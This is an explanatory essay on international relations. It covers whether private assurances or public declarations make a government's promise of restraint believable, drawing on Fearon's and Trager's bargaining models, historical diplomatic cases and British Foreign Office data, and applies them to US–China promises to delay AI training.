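# Private diplomatic assurances and public declarations as signals of restraint

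## Why would a rival government believe a promise to hold back?

Governments that compete over a dangerous technology sometimes promise each other restraint, meaning that they will forgo or delay something they could do and might gain from. A government can make this promise to its rival through confidential channels (a private assurance) or openly, so that citizens, allies and third states also hear it (a public declaration). Either way, the rival has to decide whether to believe it. Scholars of international relations have debated that decision for decades, mostly in the context of wars and crises. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China.

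Suppose a government is ready to train its most capable AI model yet but decides to wait six months. On Monday its envoy tells the rival's envoy in a closed meeting, and on Friday its president announces the delay publicly. Parts of this imaginary case have real counterparts. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had disclosed a delay in training, which is roughly a company's version of the president's announcement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for something closer to the closed meeting, a dialogue in which the United States and China would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents.

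The rival doesn't know which outcome the government making the promise prefers. That government may prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, or it may most want to race ahead while its rival holds back. Game theorists call these possibilities types. A state's type is what it privately is or wants, which it knows and its rival doesn't. The first type has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, who likes mutual cooperation best, and the second has those of a player in a prisoners' dilemma, who likes best to defect while the other cooperates. Models of reassurance commonly frame the uncertainty this way, as Yoder (2026) notes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*.

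A signal is a statement or act from which a rival may learn which type of state it faces. States can shape their signals to create an impression, but they cannot do the same with what the political scientist Robert Jervis called indices, such as population or resources. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016) uses this contrast to explain why diplomats so often distrust what they hear.

A promise to hold back is hard to believe because a government that means to keep it and one that secretly plans to race both have a reason to make it. A rival that expects a race can speed up its own AI training or restrict chip sales, and both governments want to prevent that. In Yoder's account, a state tries to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt that state. The incentive to misrepresent is what a state would gain if its rival believed something false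 about it.

A rival might think there is a 40% chance that a government intends to hold back. If the government would promise restraint whatever its intentions, hearing the promise leaves that estimate at 40%. Statements that require no sacrifice to make and don't change any later options or payoffs are called cheap talk.

### Fearon's account

The standard statement of the difficulty comes from *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). War is costly and risky, so under very broad conditions there is some settlement that two rational governments would both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes miss it. He thought it was not enough to give the familiar answer that leaders know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that the other side doesn't, because governments could share this information by talking. He wondered, for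 example, why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

A small model shows why asking may not help. State A can seize any share x of a prize both states want, and state B can then give way or fight. Let p be A's chance of winning a war and c be B's cost of fighting, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. War is worth 1 − p − c to B and giving way is worth 1 − x, so B gives way as long as x is no greater than p + c. If A knows c, it takes exactly p + c and there is no war.

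If A doesn't know c, B's cost of war, it has to gamble. Suppose, for illustration, that each side is equally likely to win and that c is either 0.1 or 0.3. A can take 0.6 without starting a war. If it takes 0.8, B gives way if its cost is high and fights if its cost is low. If A's own cost of war is 0.1 and it sees a 60% chance that B's cost is high, taking 0.8 is worth 0.64 to A on average, compared with 0.6 for the safe choice. So A takes 0.8 and accepts a 40% risk of a war it could have avoided by taking less.

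Now suppose B speaks first. If B's cost is low, it would like to say so, and A would like to know, since it would then take only 0.6. But B would say the same thing if its cost were high, because it would still rather lose 0.6 than 0.8. So A learns nothing and takes 0.8 as before. Fearon proves this more generally. If the announcement doesn't affect either side's payoffs, then in any equilibrium (a set of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own) where A doesn't choose its demand at random, A demands the same thing whatever B says, so the risk of war doesn't change.

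The same thing happened to real diplomats in the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary, Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

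States have reasons to hide their strength as well as to exaggerate it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia did about how good its army had become. But Fearon points out that telling the Russians would have been useless or worse, because they had no reason to believe a bare claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan could have spoiled it. A government that wanted to prove its AI delay by opening its data centers would face a similar choice, since inspectors would see what it has as well as what it isn't running.

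In Fearon's account, an announcement is informative only if it carries a cost that a government that did not mean it would be unwilling to bear. A costly signal is a statement or act that itself imposes a cost on the sender, either at once or in some later event. Common methods include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and creating domestic political costs that the leader will bear if the announcement proves false. Scholars call these political costs audience costs, and foreign audiences can impose them too.

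In the earlier example, the rival sees a 40% chance that the government is honest. Suppose every honest government would publicly promise restraint, but the promise is risky enough for a liar that only one in four governments planning to race would make it. Hearing the promise should then raise the rival's estimate to about 73% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25)). The honest government need not suffer anything, because Yoder's condition is that the signal be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender. The calculation doesn't establish whether public promises actually carry this risk.

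Game theorists call a message costless if it is free to send, even if the listener reacts by taking $100 from the sender. A message that costs $100 to send is a costly signal, though the sender loses the same amount either way. A costless message can still be believable if the listener's reaction would make lying unattractive. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) illustrates this with a job interview. An employer who cannot check an applicant's claims of experience should discount them if they simply lead to better pay. But if the better job is a pilot's and the worse one a flight steward's, the applicant's word about flying hours is worth something, because a liar may end up flying the plane. Rival governments share fewer interests than an airline and its pilots, and scholars disagree about whether they share enough for costless promises to be believed.

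### Threats and assurances

State B in the model is threatening to fight, and if it is bluffing, it wants A to think it is more willing to fight than it is. A government that bluffs when it promises to delay its AI model wants to look less dangerous than it is. Yoder defines the two situations by this difference. In coercive bargaining, states try to exaggerate the conflict between their goals and the other side's, while in reassurance they try to play it down. The argument about cheap talk applies to reassurance too, because a government that intends to race will say whatever would get its rival to slow down.

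July 1914 is another example of this. While Berlin was discounting Russia's warnings, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was pretending to go along with a British proposal for a conference to mediate the dispute, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this pretence may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, did not grasp until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. The tactic was old. In a passage Trager cites, the French writer on diplomacy François de Callières advised in 1716 that a threat should come just before the blow, so that its target has no time to find allies.

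Real messages often combine threats and assurances. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who also believes that stopping will save him. The envoy on Monday might have added that training would restart the day the rival began a run of its own. That would attach a threat to the assurance, and the message would work only if the rival believed both. If a government boasts of its AI lead to win concessions in trade talks and promises a pause the same week, its rival has reason to suspect that the lead is smaller than claimed and that work will continue despite the promise.

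Scholars have studied threats far more than assurances. Knopf judged in 2010 that security assurances were perhaps the least studied way in which states try to influence each other for the sake of their security. Yoder argues that findings about threats don't transfer to assurances, and that convincing a rival of one's good intentions is systematically harder than convincing it of one's resolve.

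A rival may doubt even a sincere promise. Fearon's article contains another explanation for war, the commitment problem, in which each side understands the other's motives perfectly and still cannot rely on the bargain. In his example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would like best of all to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to prevent it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligent AI and gives more weight to commitment. That emphasis seems right for a promise that has to last six months. The rival could believe the promise when it is made and still worry about month five, when the temptation to start early may have grown. A signal that only reveals present intentions does nothing to address this worry, but one that ensures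 a government would be hurt by breaking its promise might.

### Private statements, secret agreements and covert action

The envoy's remark in the closed meeting is a private statement, and the other government owes nothing in return. If the rival's envoy had replied that his government would wait too, and the two governments had settled terms and kept them hidden, they would have made a secret agreement. States make such agreements more often than one might think. In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, Deeks (2017) cites a July 2017 deal between Russia and the United States to bar Iranian-backed foreign fighters from certain areas in Syria.

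American law distinguishes covert action, such as sabotage of a rival's data center, from diplomacy. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends its role not to be apparent or publicly acknowledged, and expressly excludes "traditional diplomatic" activities. An envoy who speaks in confidence hides the conversation from the public, but the rival knows who is talking.

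Some of the best-known work on secret signaling concerns covert action. In *Covert Communication* (2017), Carson and Yarhi-Milo argued against the common view that secrecy conveys nothing, using cases in which Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan signaled resolve. In *Article Review 76* (2017), O'Rourke found the article persuasive overall but asked why a rival wouldn't take a covert intervention as a sign of weakness, given that an open one costs more. Even a covert intervention uses up money and weapons, which a promise made in a closed meeting does not, so a finding that covert wars convey resolve gives little direct support for believing a private promise of restraint.

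### The older view and its critics

On the older view, a rival government can learn something from a public declaration of restraint but nothing from a private assurance. Schelling wrote that words are "cheap, not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary." The case for going public came from models of audience costs. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) summarizes these models as implying that leaders must make their threats openly because they cannot tie their own hands in private. Fearon himself allowed that cheap talk can affect some kinds of bargaining, and that a state which often deals with others in similar situations may have a reputation to protect. Many who followed him were less careful about these exceptions, and Trager complained that the field had neglected private diplomacy as a result.

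Later work disputes both halves of this view. Trager argues that private threats can be informative, and Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that secret reassurance between enemies can be too. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that cooperative statements can reassure even without the costly acts that earlier models required. On the public side, Trager's 2016 review lists a wide range of scholars who doubt that audience costs influence crises much.

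In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 archival documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963. They found that private statements affected the White House's estimates of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, and that actions affected them more than either. This is evidence against the view that only public statements matter. But the finding is about threats, because the White House was judging how willing the Soviet Union was to fight, whereas a government that promises to wait six months is trying to convince its rival that it will hold back.

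## How can a private statement inform a rival when nothing is staked in public?

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Though the reply was confidential, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought it had created a "new situation" between the two countries, and Trager argues in his 2010 article that Bismarck was right. The Tsar, who had expected a promise of neutrality, was openly disturbed for days. From then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. According to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, Bismarck's warning led Russia to give up the idea of declaring war.

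On the older view, Russia should have learned nothing from this reply, because Germany gave up nothing by sending it and the German public never heard it. The political scientist Anne Sartori has argued that governments hesitate to bluff even in private because they want to keep a reputation for honesty, but Germany's wording was too noncommittal for anyone to call it a lie later.

Trager thinks the danger for Germany was that Russia would believe the message and might then ally with France, which Germany had defeated six years earlier. Bismarck wrote in a circular that even a tacit threat might drive the Tsar into alliances that would hurt both countries. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk, so Russia could infer that Germany cared a good deal about Austria. Russia and France did not become allies until about fifteen years later, after many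 other quarrels, but it is enough for the argument that both sides saw the danger in 1876.

Trager (2017), in *Diplomacy*, finds the same worry in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy told his advisers they could not simply announce that they would destroy the Soviet missiles in four days, because the Soviets might announce within three that the missiles would have nuclear warheads. He worried about what the Soviets would do if they believed the threat, not about whether they would believe it.

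### A threat, step by step

In most earlier models of crises, a state that receives a threat can only give way or stand firm, so a bluffer can always back down safely and threats reveal nothing. Real governments have more options. After Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened each other over Berlin in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources around the world, and Kennedy began to consider a nuclear first strike more seriously. When Britain refused to support a European congress in 1864, Napoleon III of France said he would have to change his alliances.

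Trager's model has three stages. First, one state (the sender) either makes a cheap-talk threat to fight if its rival (the target) takes some action, or says nothing. The target then decides whether to take the action and whether to prepare for war by finding allies, building arms or mobilizing troops. Preparations cost something even if there is no war, but they make the target more likely to win one and make fighting less painful for it. Finally, each side decides whether to go to war, and either can start one alone. Neither side knows the other's cost of fighting.

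The result changes because the target is free to attack. A sender that bluffs may end up at war with a rival that armed in response to the bluff.

### A worked example

Suppose the two states are dividing a prize worth 1. The sender has 0.6 of it and the target 0.4, and the target is considering an action that would move 0.2 from the sender to itself. The winner of a war takes everything. The sender would win half the time against an unprepared target but only 30% of the time against a prepared one. Preparing costs the target 0.2, but its cost of fighting would be 0.585 higher if it were unprepared.

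A target that complies with the threat keeps 0.4. If it prepares and fights, it pays 0.2 to prepare and has a 70% chance of winning the prize, so war is worth 0.5 to it minus its cost of fighting. It therefore prefers war if its cost of fighting is below 0.1. Trager spreads the costs of prepared targets evenly between 0.015 and 0.265, so 34% of targets would rather fight than comply. Such a target attacks even if the sender was bluffing, because taking the action and staying at peace would leave it with 0.6 minus the 0.2 it spent on preparing, which is less than war is worth to it.

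If the sender says nothing, the target takes the action and the sender has 0.4 left. If the sender threatens, there is a 66% chance that it keeps 0.6 and a 34% chance that it has to fight a prepared target, which is worth 0.3 minus its own cost of war. On average a threat is worth 0.498 − 0.34 × that cost, which is better than 0.4 if the cost is below about 0.288. But a sender whose threat failed to stop an unprepared target would start a war only if its cost was below 0.1, because that war is worth 0.5 minus the cost, so senders with costs between 0.1 and 0.288 are bluffing when they threaten.

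The article prints the sender's range of costs as 0.15 to 0.75, with cut-offs at 0.235 and 0.42, but on Trager's other numbers nobody in that range would fight. A range of 0.015 to 0.615, with the cut-offs at 0.1 and about 0.288, reproduces the beliefs he reports, so the table uses it. Out of 1,000 possible senders, spread evenly over the range:

| Sender's cost of war | Number of senders | Threatens? | Would start a war over the action? |
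|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 to 0.1 | about 140 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.288 | about 315 | Yes | No |
| 0.288 to 0.615 | about 545 | No | No |

Before hearing anything, the target estimates a 14% chance that the sender would fight over the action, or 140 out of 1,000 senders. A threat rules out the 545 senders who would have kept quiet, which raises the estimate to 140 out of 455, or 31%, and the target backs down 66% of the time. If the sender says nothing, the estimate falls to 0%, so the target never backs down.

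Most of these threats are bluffs, but they still usually work. For a target that is only just unwilling to fight, complying is worth 0.4. Taking the action without preparing is worth about 0.36 on average, because there is a 31% chance of war and fighting unprepared would be worth −0.185 to the target. It could also prepare before taking the action, but the burden of preparing would cancel out the gain.

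The result depends on the target's preparations hurting the sender. If those preparations did not change the target's chance of winning or its cost of fighting, a weak sender could threaten, fail and still get the 0.4 it would have had without threatening. All 1,000 senders would then threaten, and the target's estimate would stay at 14%. Trager proves that in this case no threat can influence what the target does, as long as neither side chooses its strategy at random.

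The mechanism works equally well in private and in public, because the target can arm or look for allies whether the warning comes in a closed meeting or a televised speech. One of Trager's public examples is a warning by Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, that Russia's conduct in Georgia could harm relations for years. A public threat may also create audience costs, but those would be a separate reason to believe it.

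The model also implies that giving the target better ways to protect itself can make threats against it more believable, because fewer senders will threaten it lightly.

It is less clear that such threats prevent wars, although Trager reports that they do in his simulations. In one version, where the costs of prepared targets run up to 0.29, he puts the risk of war at 4%, compared with 14% if the two sides cannot communicate. But 4% is only the chance that a sender who would have started a war meets a target who would rather fight than comply. Such a target would also attack a bluffer, and including those wars brings the risk to about 17%. In the main example it is about 15%, slightly higher than with no communication. The model explains how a private threat can be informative, but on these numbers it doesn't show that the information makes peace more likely.

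### When threats stop being informative

In the example, the chance that the target would rather fight than comply is 34%. If it were below about 31%, with everything else the same, threatening would be so safe that too many weak senders would do it. Some targets would respond by taking the action without preparing, which would make bluffing even safer, and threats would soon convey no information.

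Above about 37%, the most warlike senders attack without warning, because the risk that the target would use a warning to prepare and then fight is too high for them. Threats become rarer and more informative, and near the top of the range a threat raises the target's estimate from 14% to 49%. But silence now lowers the estimate only to 13%, since a silent sender may be planning a surprise attack. Once the chance that the target would fight passes 50%, nobody makes threats.

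Trager calls some of the resulting wars "diplomatically avoidable." The target would have complied if it had known that the sender was serious, but the sender chose not to tell it. He illustrates the sender's reasoning with Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. If Israel had first threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defenses and kept building. In earlier models weak states pretend to be strong, but in Trager's, strong states also pretend to be weak, so a rival's silence is poor evidence that it means no harm.

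Even when all the conditions for an informative equilibrium hold, there is another equilibrium in which the target ignores whatever the sender says. The sender then has no reason to match its words to its intentions, so the target is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk model has one. Trager finds it less plausible than the informative one because it requires the weakest senders to make threats that they would regret if the target believed them. But he accepts that only historical cases can show which equilibrium is closer to what governments do.

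The model also relies on the target being able to take only a fixed amount of the prize. If the target could arm and then take as much more as its new strength allowed, it would have no need to attack, and bluffing would be safe again. Trager acknowledges this. His model assumes that states are indifferent to risk, and he replies that threats could still be informative if they were not. He adds that the amount is fixed in some real disputes.

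### Asking for everything

A government can also show how much something matters to it by passing up a smaller gain, even if it expects no hostile reaction. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) begins with a case from 1859. The kingdom of Piedmont was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that it demobilize. Under a proposed compromise, Piedmont would disarm and Austria would pull its troops back from the border. Austria rejected this in private and insisted that Piedmont disarm without an Austrian withdrawal. The British ambassador in Vienna, Lord Loftus, wrote that he had "not the smallest hope" of Austria agreeing to the compromise. Austria invaded Piedmont that April.

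The opportunity cost of Austria's demand was the better outcome it might have had by proposing a compromise that Piedmont was much more likely to accept. If Austria had been willing to settle for that compromise, it would have had good reason to say so. Trager infers that Loftus probably reasoned this way, but the ambassador may have had other grounds for his pessimism.

The model behind this argument has three possible settlements, in which the target concedes little, an intermediate amount or nearly everything. The sender says what it will fight for, the target chooses a settlement, and the sender then decides whether to go to war. The target cannot attack, so a weak sender that asks for too much never has to fight, but it may get less than it could have had.

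In an invented example, war is worth 35 to every sender. A weak sender values the worst settlement at 40, the compromise at 60 and the best settlement at 80, so it would never fight. It thinks 20% of targets would concede everything to avoid a war and another 40% would go as far as the compromise. It does better to ask for the compromise, which gets it 52 on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). Asking for everything would get it 48 (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40), because most targets would rather face a war than give so much.

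A resolved sender values the compromise at 30 and would rather fight than accept it. If it asks for the compromise, it will end up at war, which is worth 35 to it. If it asks for everything, it gets 44 on average (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 35). There may also be an intermediate sender that would fight for the compromise but not for more. It asks for the compromise, as the weak sender does. Only resolved senders ask for everything, so the target can be certain that a sender who does so is resolved.

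This fails if the target is too likely to give in. If half of all targets would concede everything and another 30% would accept the compromise, the weak sender would get 60 by asking for everything and 56 by asking for the compromise. It would therefore bluff by asking for everything, and the size of a demand would no longer show which senders would fight for it.

According to Trager, the argument holds only if a larger demand is less likely to succeed even when the other side believes it, and if both sides gain something from avoiding war. Fearon's model doesn't meet the second condition. In it, State A takes as much as it knows State B will tolerate, so B gains nothing by proving that it is serious. Trager thinks real bargaining is usually less one-sided. He notes that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis were very relieved to get the missiles out without an air strike, which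 would make little sense if the Soviets had kept all the benefits of peace.

Trager's most detailed modern example is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait City within two days and all of Kuwait within seven, after Iraq had offered to do so in four and 21 days. The shorter timetable would have forced Iraqi troops to leave equipment behind. By insisting on it, the United States gave up a slower withdrawal that it could probably have had, so Iraq could infer that Washington would rather fight than accept one. Trager notes that Iraq had many other signals, which makes it hard to say how much this one added.

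Asking for less is risky too, because it can look like weakness. After Prussia captured Napoleon III in 1870, the French asked foreign powers to help start peace talks and said what they were willing to concede. The British ambassador concluded that the French would give up almost anything except territory. In the model, a request for a compromise also makes the target more confident that the sender would settle for less. Weak senders ask anyway, because they would probably get nothing if they demanded everything.

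### What British diplomats recorded

Cases like 1859 and 1876 are easy to find if one looks for them, so Trager also gathered evidence more systematically for his 2017 book. He used the Confidential Print, a record of papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. According to *How Perceptions of Intentions Form* (Trager 2017), the Print contains nearly every important Foreign Office document from the 1850s on. More than twenty students worked on the data between 2007 and 2014.

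*The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to the book, describes one of two datasets, a collection of the conclusions that British officials drew about Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia between 1855 and July 1914. Each entry pairs a conclusion with the reason given for it, so a conclusion with two reasons counts twice. Sartori noted in a review of the book that many more of these conclusions came from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons building.

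The other dataset covers demands, offers and assurances by the European great powers from 1900 to 1914. The Open University of Kazakhstan's *Статистический анализ дипломатической коммуникации*, a Russian-language lecture that summarizes the book's statistical chapter, reports 955 statements. Governments made 83% of them in private, and slightly more than half were offers or assurances. The researchers counted a statement as having an effect if the papers showed directly that a British observer believed its content more than before. More often, they counted one because diplomats or leaders proposed an action or changed their plans in response to it.

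By this measure, about three quarters of private threats and offers had an effect, so governments probably don't ignore what they hear in private. But the measure doesn't show why they listened, because the result would look much the same if British officials had been relying on a rival's reputation or on their personal knowledge of an ambassador.

Public threats had an effect even more often, in 89% of cases. In a statistical model that allows for other influences, the predicted chance that a threat would convince the British of a state's aggressive intentions was 84% if the state made it privately and 94% if it made it publicly. The British were also nearly certain of their conclusions more often after public threats (68%) than after private ones (48%). This is some support for audience costs, because the mechanisms in Trager's two models give no advantage to speaking publicly.

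The Open University of Kazakhstan reports no such advantage for offers. A higher share of private offers than of public ones influenced the British. However, only about 160 of the 955 statements were public, and a government may choose to make an offer privately because it is serious. A government can also believe an offer without feeling reassured by the state that made it. British officials often took a friendly approach by one power as a sign that it had aggressive plans against another. Trager built both models for threats, which leaves open whether they fit promises of restraint.

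The data also allow a test of the idea that threats are informative because they risk a hostile reaction. A weak state has more to lose if its rival turns against it, so its threats should be more convincing, and the Open University of Kazakhstan reports that they are. During the Moroccan crisis of 1905, a German ambassador warned that the German army would cross the French border if France kept threatening military measures against the sultan. The warning had no recorded effect on what the French or British thought Germany intended. But when France, a comparatively weak power, made demands over the Nigerian border in 1903, the British concluded that it would insist on them.

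There is much less statistical evidence for the argument about the scope of demands. Trager could not test whether larger demands made threats more believable. He did look at how the British interpreted private concessions, but there were only 14 cases. In those, the British expected further concessions from weaker states but not from states clearly stronger than the state receiving the concession. For now, the opportunity-cost argument depends mostly on the model and on individual episodes such as the one in 1859.

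### Objections from other scholars

*Roundtable XI-16* (2020), by Maddux, Hall and colleagues, contains four scholars' reviews of the book. All four admired it, and Brian Rathbun, a longstanding critic of models that treat states as rational, called it a landmark. The reviewers also had doubts about the records and the theory.

Sartori was concerned about the documents, because diplomats write to win arguments and impress their superiors as well as to report what they think. They are often in a hurry and may not know exactly why they have reached a conclusion. Foreign Office staff may also write more about what they hear from other diplomats than about military matters, which would weaken any claim that the British learned more from diplomacy than from armies. Todd Hall added that the archive cannot show what officials overlooked. The figure of three quarters is therefore probably too high,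 since a remark that nobody took seriously was less likely to end up in a report to London.

Hall also asked whether the results would hold elsewhere. The diplomats of the European great powers were experienced and largely agreed on the aims and rules of diplomacy. The Bolsheviks at first did not, and diplomacy has acquired many new institutions since 1914. Trager acknowledges in the book that his findings depend partly on a particular international culture, but leaves the matter to later research.

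Rathbun questioned whether the models describe rational states. If a government asks for far too much, the other side could ignore the demand and make a counteroffer instead of walking out. A state that receives a threat on one issue would hurt itself by ending cooperation that benefits it on others. Rathbun thinks states do walk out and end cooperation, but out of anger and spite, and that threats are informative because everyone expects this reaction.

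In his reply in Maddux and colleagues, Trager gave the example of a state told to abandon its nuclear weapons program or face war. Offering to give up some conventional weapons would weaken the state without removing the reason for the war, so even a perfectly calm government might look for an ally or strike first. This answer works well for demands of that kind, but less well when the two sides could easily divide what they are disputing. Trager conceded that his models require each side to have certain expectations about how the other will react, and that these may come from culture or emotion. Governments sometimes see every concession as weakness because they expect to, and the expectation then sustains itself.

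The fourth reviewer, Marcus Holmes, pointed out that two governments may disagree about what counts as a large demand. Trager agreed, but said that all deliberate communication depends on some shared understanding. Holmes also distinguished resolve from intentions. Austria showed that it would not back down when it refused the compromise in 1859, but it could have kept negotiating or looked for allies instead of fighting.

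Holmes's last objection was that most of the book's cases concern what a government will do in the next few days, weeks or months. A large demand may reveal what a government wants today, but its leaders or their aims may change during a dispute that lasts for years, such as one over a nuclear program. In his reply, Trager agreed that scholars have studied these long-term processes too little.

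## Does the same logic work for promises of restraint?

A government that threatens a rival takes a risk if the rival believes the threat. In Trager's model, the rival may then arm, find allies or attack, and this danger keeps many weak states from bluffing. A rival that believes a promise of restraint may instead lower its guard, which lets a government that secretly means to race pull ahead. Something other than the rival's reaction therefore has to discourage false promises.

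Making a sacrifice may not be enough to prove that a government will show restraint. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 4 to a government that will wait six months and 10 to one that plans to race. If winning that trust requires a sacrifice of 3, both will make it, but if it requires 6, only the racer will. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach this conclusion for an extreme case, in which AI might let the United States threaten the survival of other countries. An aggressive government would gain more than a restrained one from heading off a preventive attack, so it would make any upfront sacrifice that the restrained one would. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, although they think regular meetings give a rival some evidence about what officials want.

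If the 4 and the 10 changed places, a gesture that required giving up 6 would work perfectly, because only the honest government would make it. Scholars disagree about which case is more common. Yoder cites the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who thinks that states with compatible goals can always find a gesture that sets them apart. Yoder is more doubtful, mainly because power changes over time. A rising state with hostile aims does best by cooperating while it is weak and revealing its aims later. In the early 2000s China showed little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, since cooperation let it grow without opposition. Rising power has the opposite effect on threats, because a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger.

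An AI race could make this problem much worse. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may learn little from a government's conduct today about what it would do with far more power, when penalties that now look large may seem trivial. The government's aims may also change, because new leaders take office or because dominance tempts the current ones. They think these obstacles shrink if the rival is unsure that AI can deliver such an advantage. The rival may then need only a little reassurance to decide against a dangerous response.

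Honest governments also have reasons to hesitate. Yoder points out that most gestures scholars recommend, such as cutting forces or forgoing an efficient weapon, leave the sender more exposed to its rival or to third parties. A government that really delays its AI model may fall behind a competitor that promised nothing. If this risk leads honest governments to make only small gestures, dishonest ones can match them without giving up much.

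### Giving restraint away

Trager argues that Austria's refusal of a compromise in 1859 was informative because Austria gave up something it could probably have had. One could try to extend this argument to promises. A government that intends to wait six months anyway could ask for something in return for the delay, perhaps a trade concession. If it promises the delay without asking for anything, it gives up that chance, and the rival might take this as a sign of good faith.

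But a government that secretly plans to race may give up less than an honest one by asking for nothing in return. Suppose the concession is worth 5 and the rival would grant it only after checking that six months had passed without a training run. The honest government gives up 5, while the racer gives up nothing because it would have failed the check. If the rival would have granted the concession as soon as it heard the promise, both governments give up 5. That is a better signal, but it still doesn't separate them if the racer gains more from the rival's trust than the honest government does.

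The argument still holds if the racer can gain more by using its AI lead than by hiding its plans. A government that wants concessions immediately can boast of its lead and demand them, but it gives up that leverage if it promises restraint. Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently press their demands at once, even if this provokes damaging opposition. So a promise of restraint is some evidence that a government is not an impatient racer, but much weaker evidence that it is not a patient one, which would rather make its demands when it is stronger.

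Yoder discusses another, related model by Trager, in which two states bargain over two issues at once. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of winning there, so its rival can believe that it cares about the other. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

Yoder thinks this argument fails for reassurance, because a hostile state wants to hide which issue it cares about. Nazi Germany told Britain and France that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union said its conduct in Eastern Europe was a temporary military necessity. China's claims in the South China Sea might be motivated by national identity or natural resources, which matter little to the United States, or by a plan to control shipping, which matters a great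 deal. A government that promised to hold back on military AI but kept training general models would leave its rival similarly unsure of its aims.

### When lying stops paying

A bare promise is informative only if racers are less likely than honest governments to make it. In an invented example, the rival again starts with a 40% estimate that the government will hold back. If every racer would make the promise too, that estimate doesn't change. If every honest government would make it but only half of the racers would, the estimate rises to 57% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5)).

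Half of the racers might stay silent because they expect to get caught. Suppose a racer gains 10 from the lie, loses 3 by hiding the work, and loses another 15 if exposed, through new sanctions, for example, or a faster program on the other side. With a 30% chance of exposure, the lie is worth 2.5 on average (10 − 3 − 4.5), so the racer promises restraint. With a 50% chance, it is worth −0.5 (10 − 3 − 7.5), so the racer stays silent. Lying stops being worthwhile when the chance of exposure reaches about 47%. If half of the racers face the lower risk and half the higher one, half will lie, and 57% is the right estimate.

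The rival can learn more by waiting, because 30% of the racers that lied will get caught. If the rival has found nothing by the time that risk has passed, its estimate that the promise was honest should rise to about 66%.

These results depend heavily on the value of the lie. The calculation assumes that the racer keeps its head start even after exposure. If it lost the head start as well, a 28% risk of exposure would be enough to deter it. If the lie were worth 30 instead of 10, the racer would make the promise even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still come out 12 ahead. Patell and Guest raise the same worry about very powerful AI.

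### Costly concealment

Hiding the work makes it harder to do well. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel point out that governments make policy through many people and organizations, who have to talk to each other, and outsiders may overhear them. A government can reduce this risk by watching its own staff and limiting who knows what, but the policy then suffers. For example, a secret AI project might have to do without some of the best engineers, or keep its teams from comparing results.

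*Supplementary Appendix for "Costly Concealment"* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) models a sender that decides whether to pursue a hostile policy and how secretly to do so. The policy is worth 1 to the sender if it is pursued openly and the rival doesn't respond. Secrecy at level s reduces this to 1 − αs, where α measures how much secrecy hampers the policy. The policy stays hidden with probability s(1 − t), where t is the transparency of the sender's political system. The rival then either accommodates the sender or contains it. Containment makes the hostile policy worthless but also reduces the rival's own payoff. Pursuing the policy reduces the sender's payoff by an amount that varies among senders and that the rival doesn't know.

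In the central case, the rival contains any hostility it sees and accommodates a sender that looks friendly. A hostile sender then has to balance the chance of staying hidden against the quality of the policy. Its best choice is to set s at 1/(2α), which always destroys half of the policy's value. A sender with no hostile policy loses nothing by looking friendly, so Yoder's later point about gestures that burden honest governments does not apply here.

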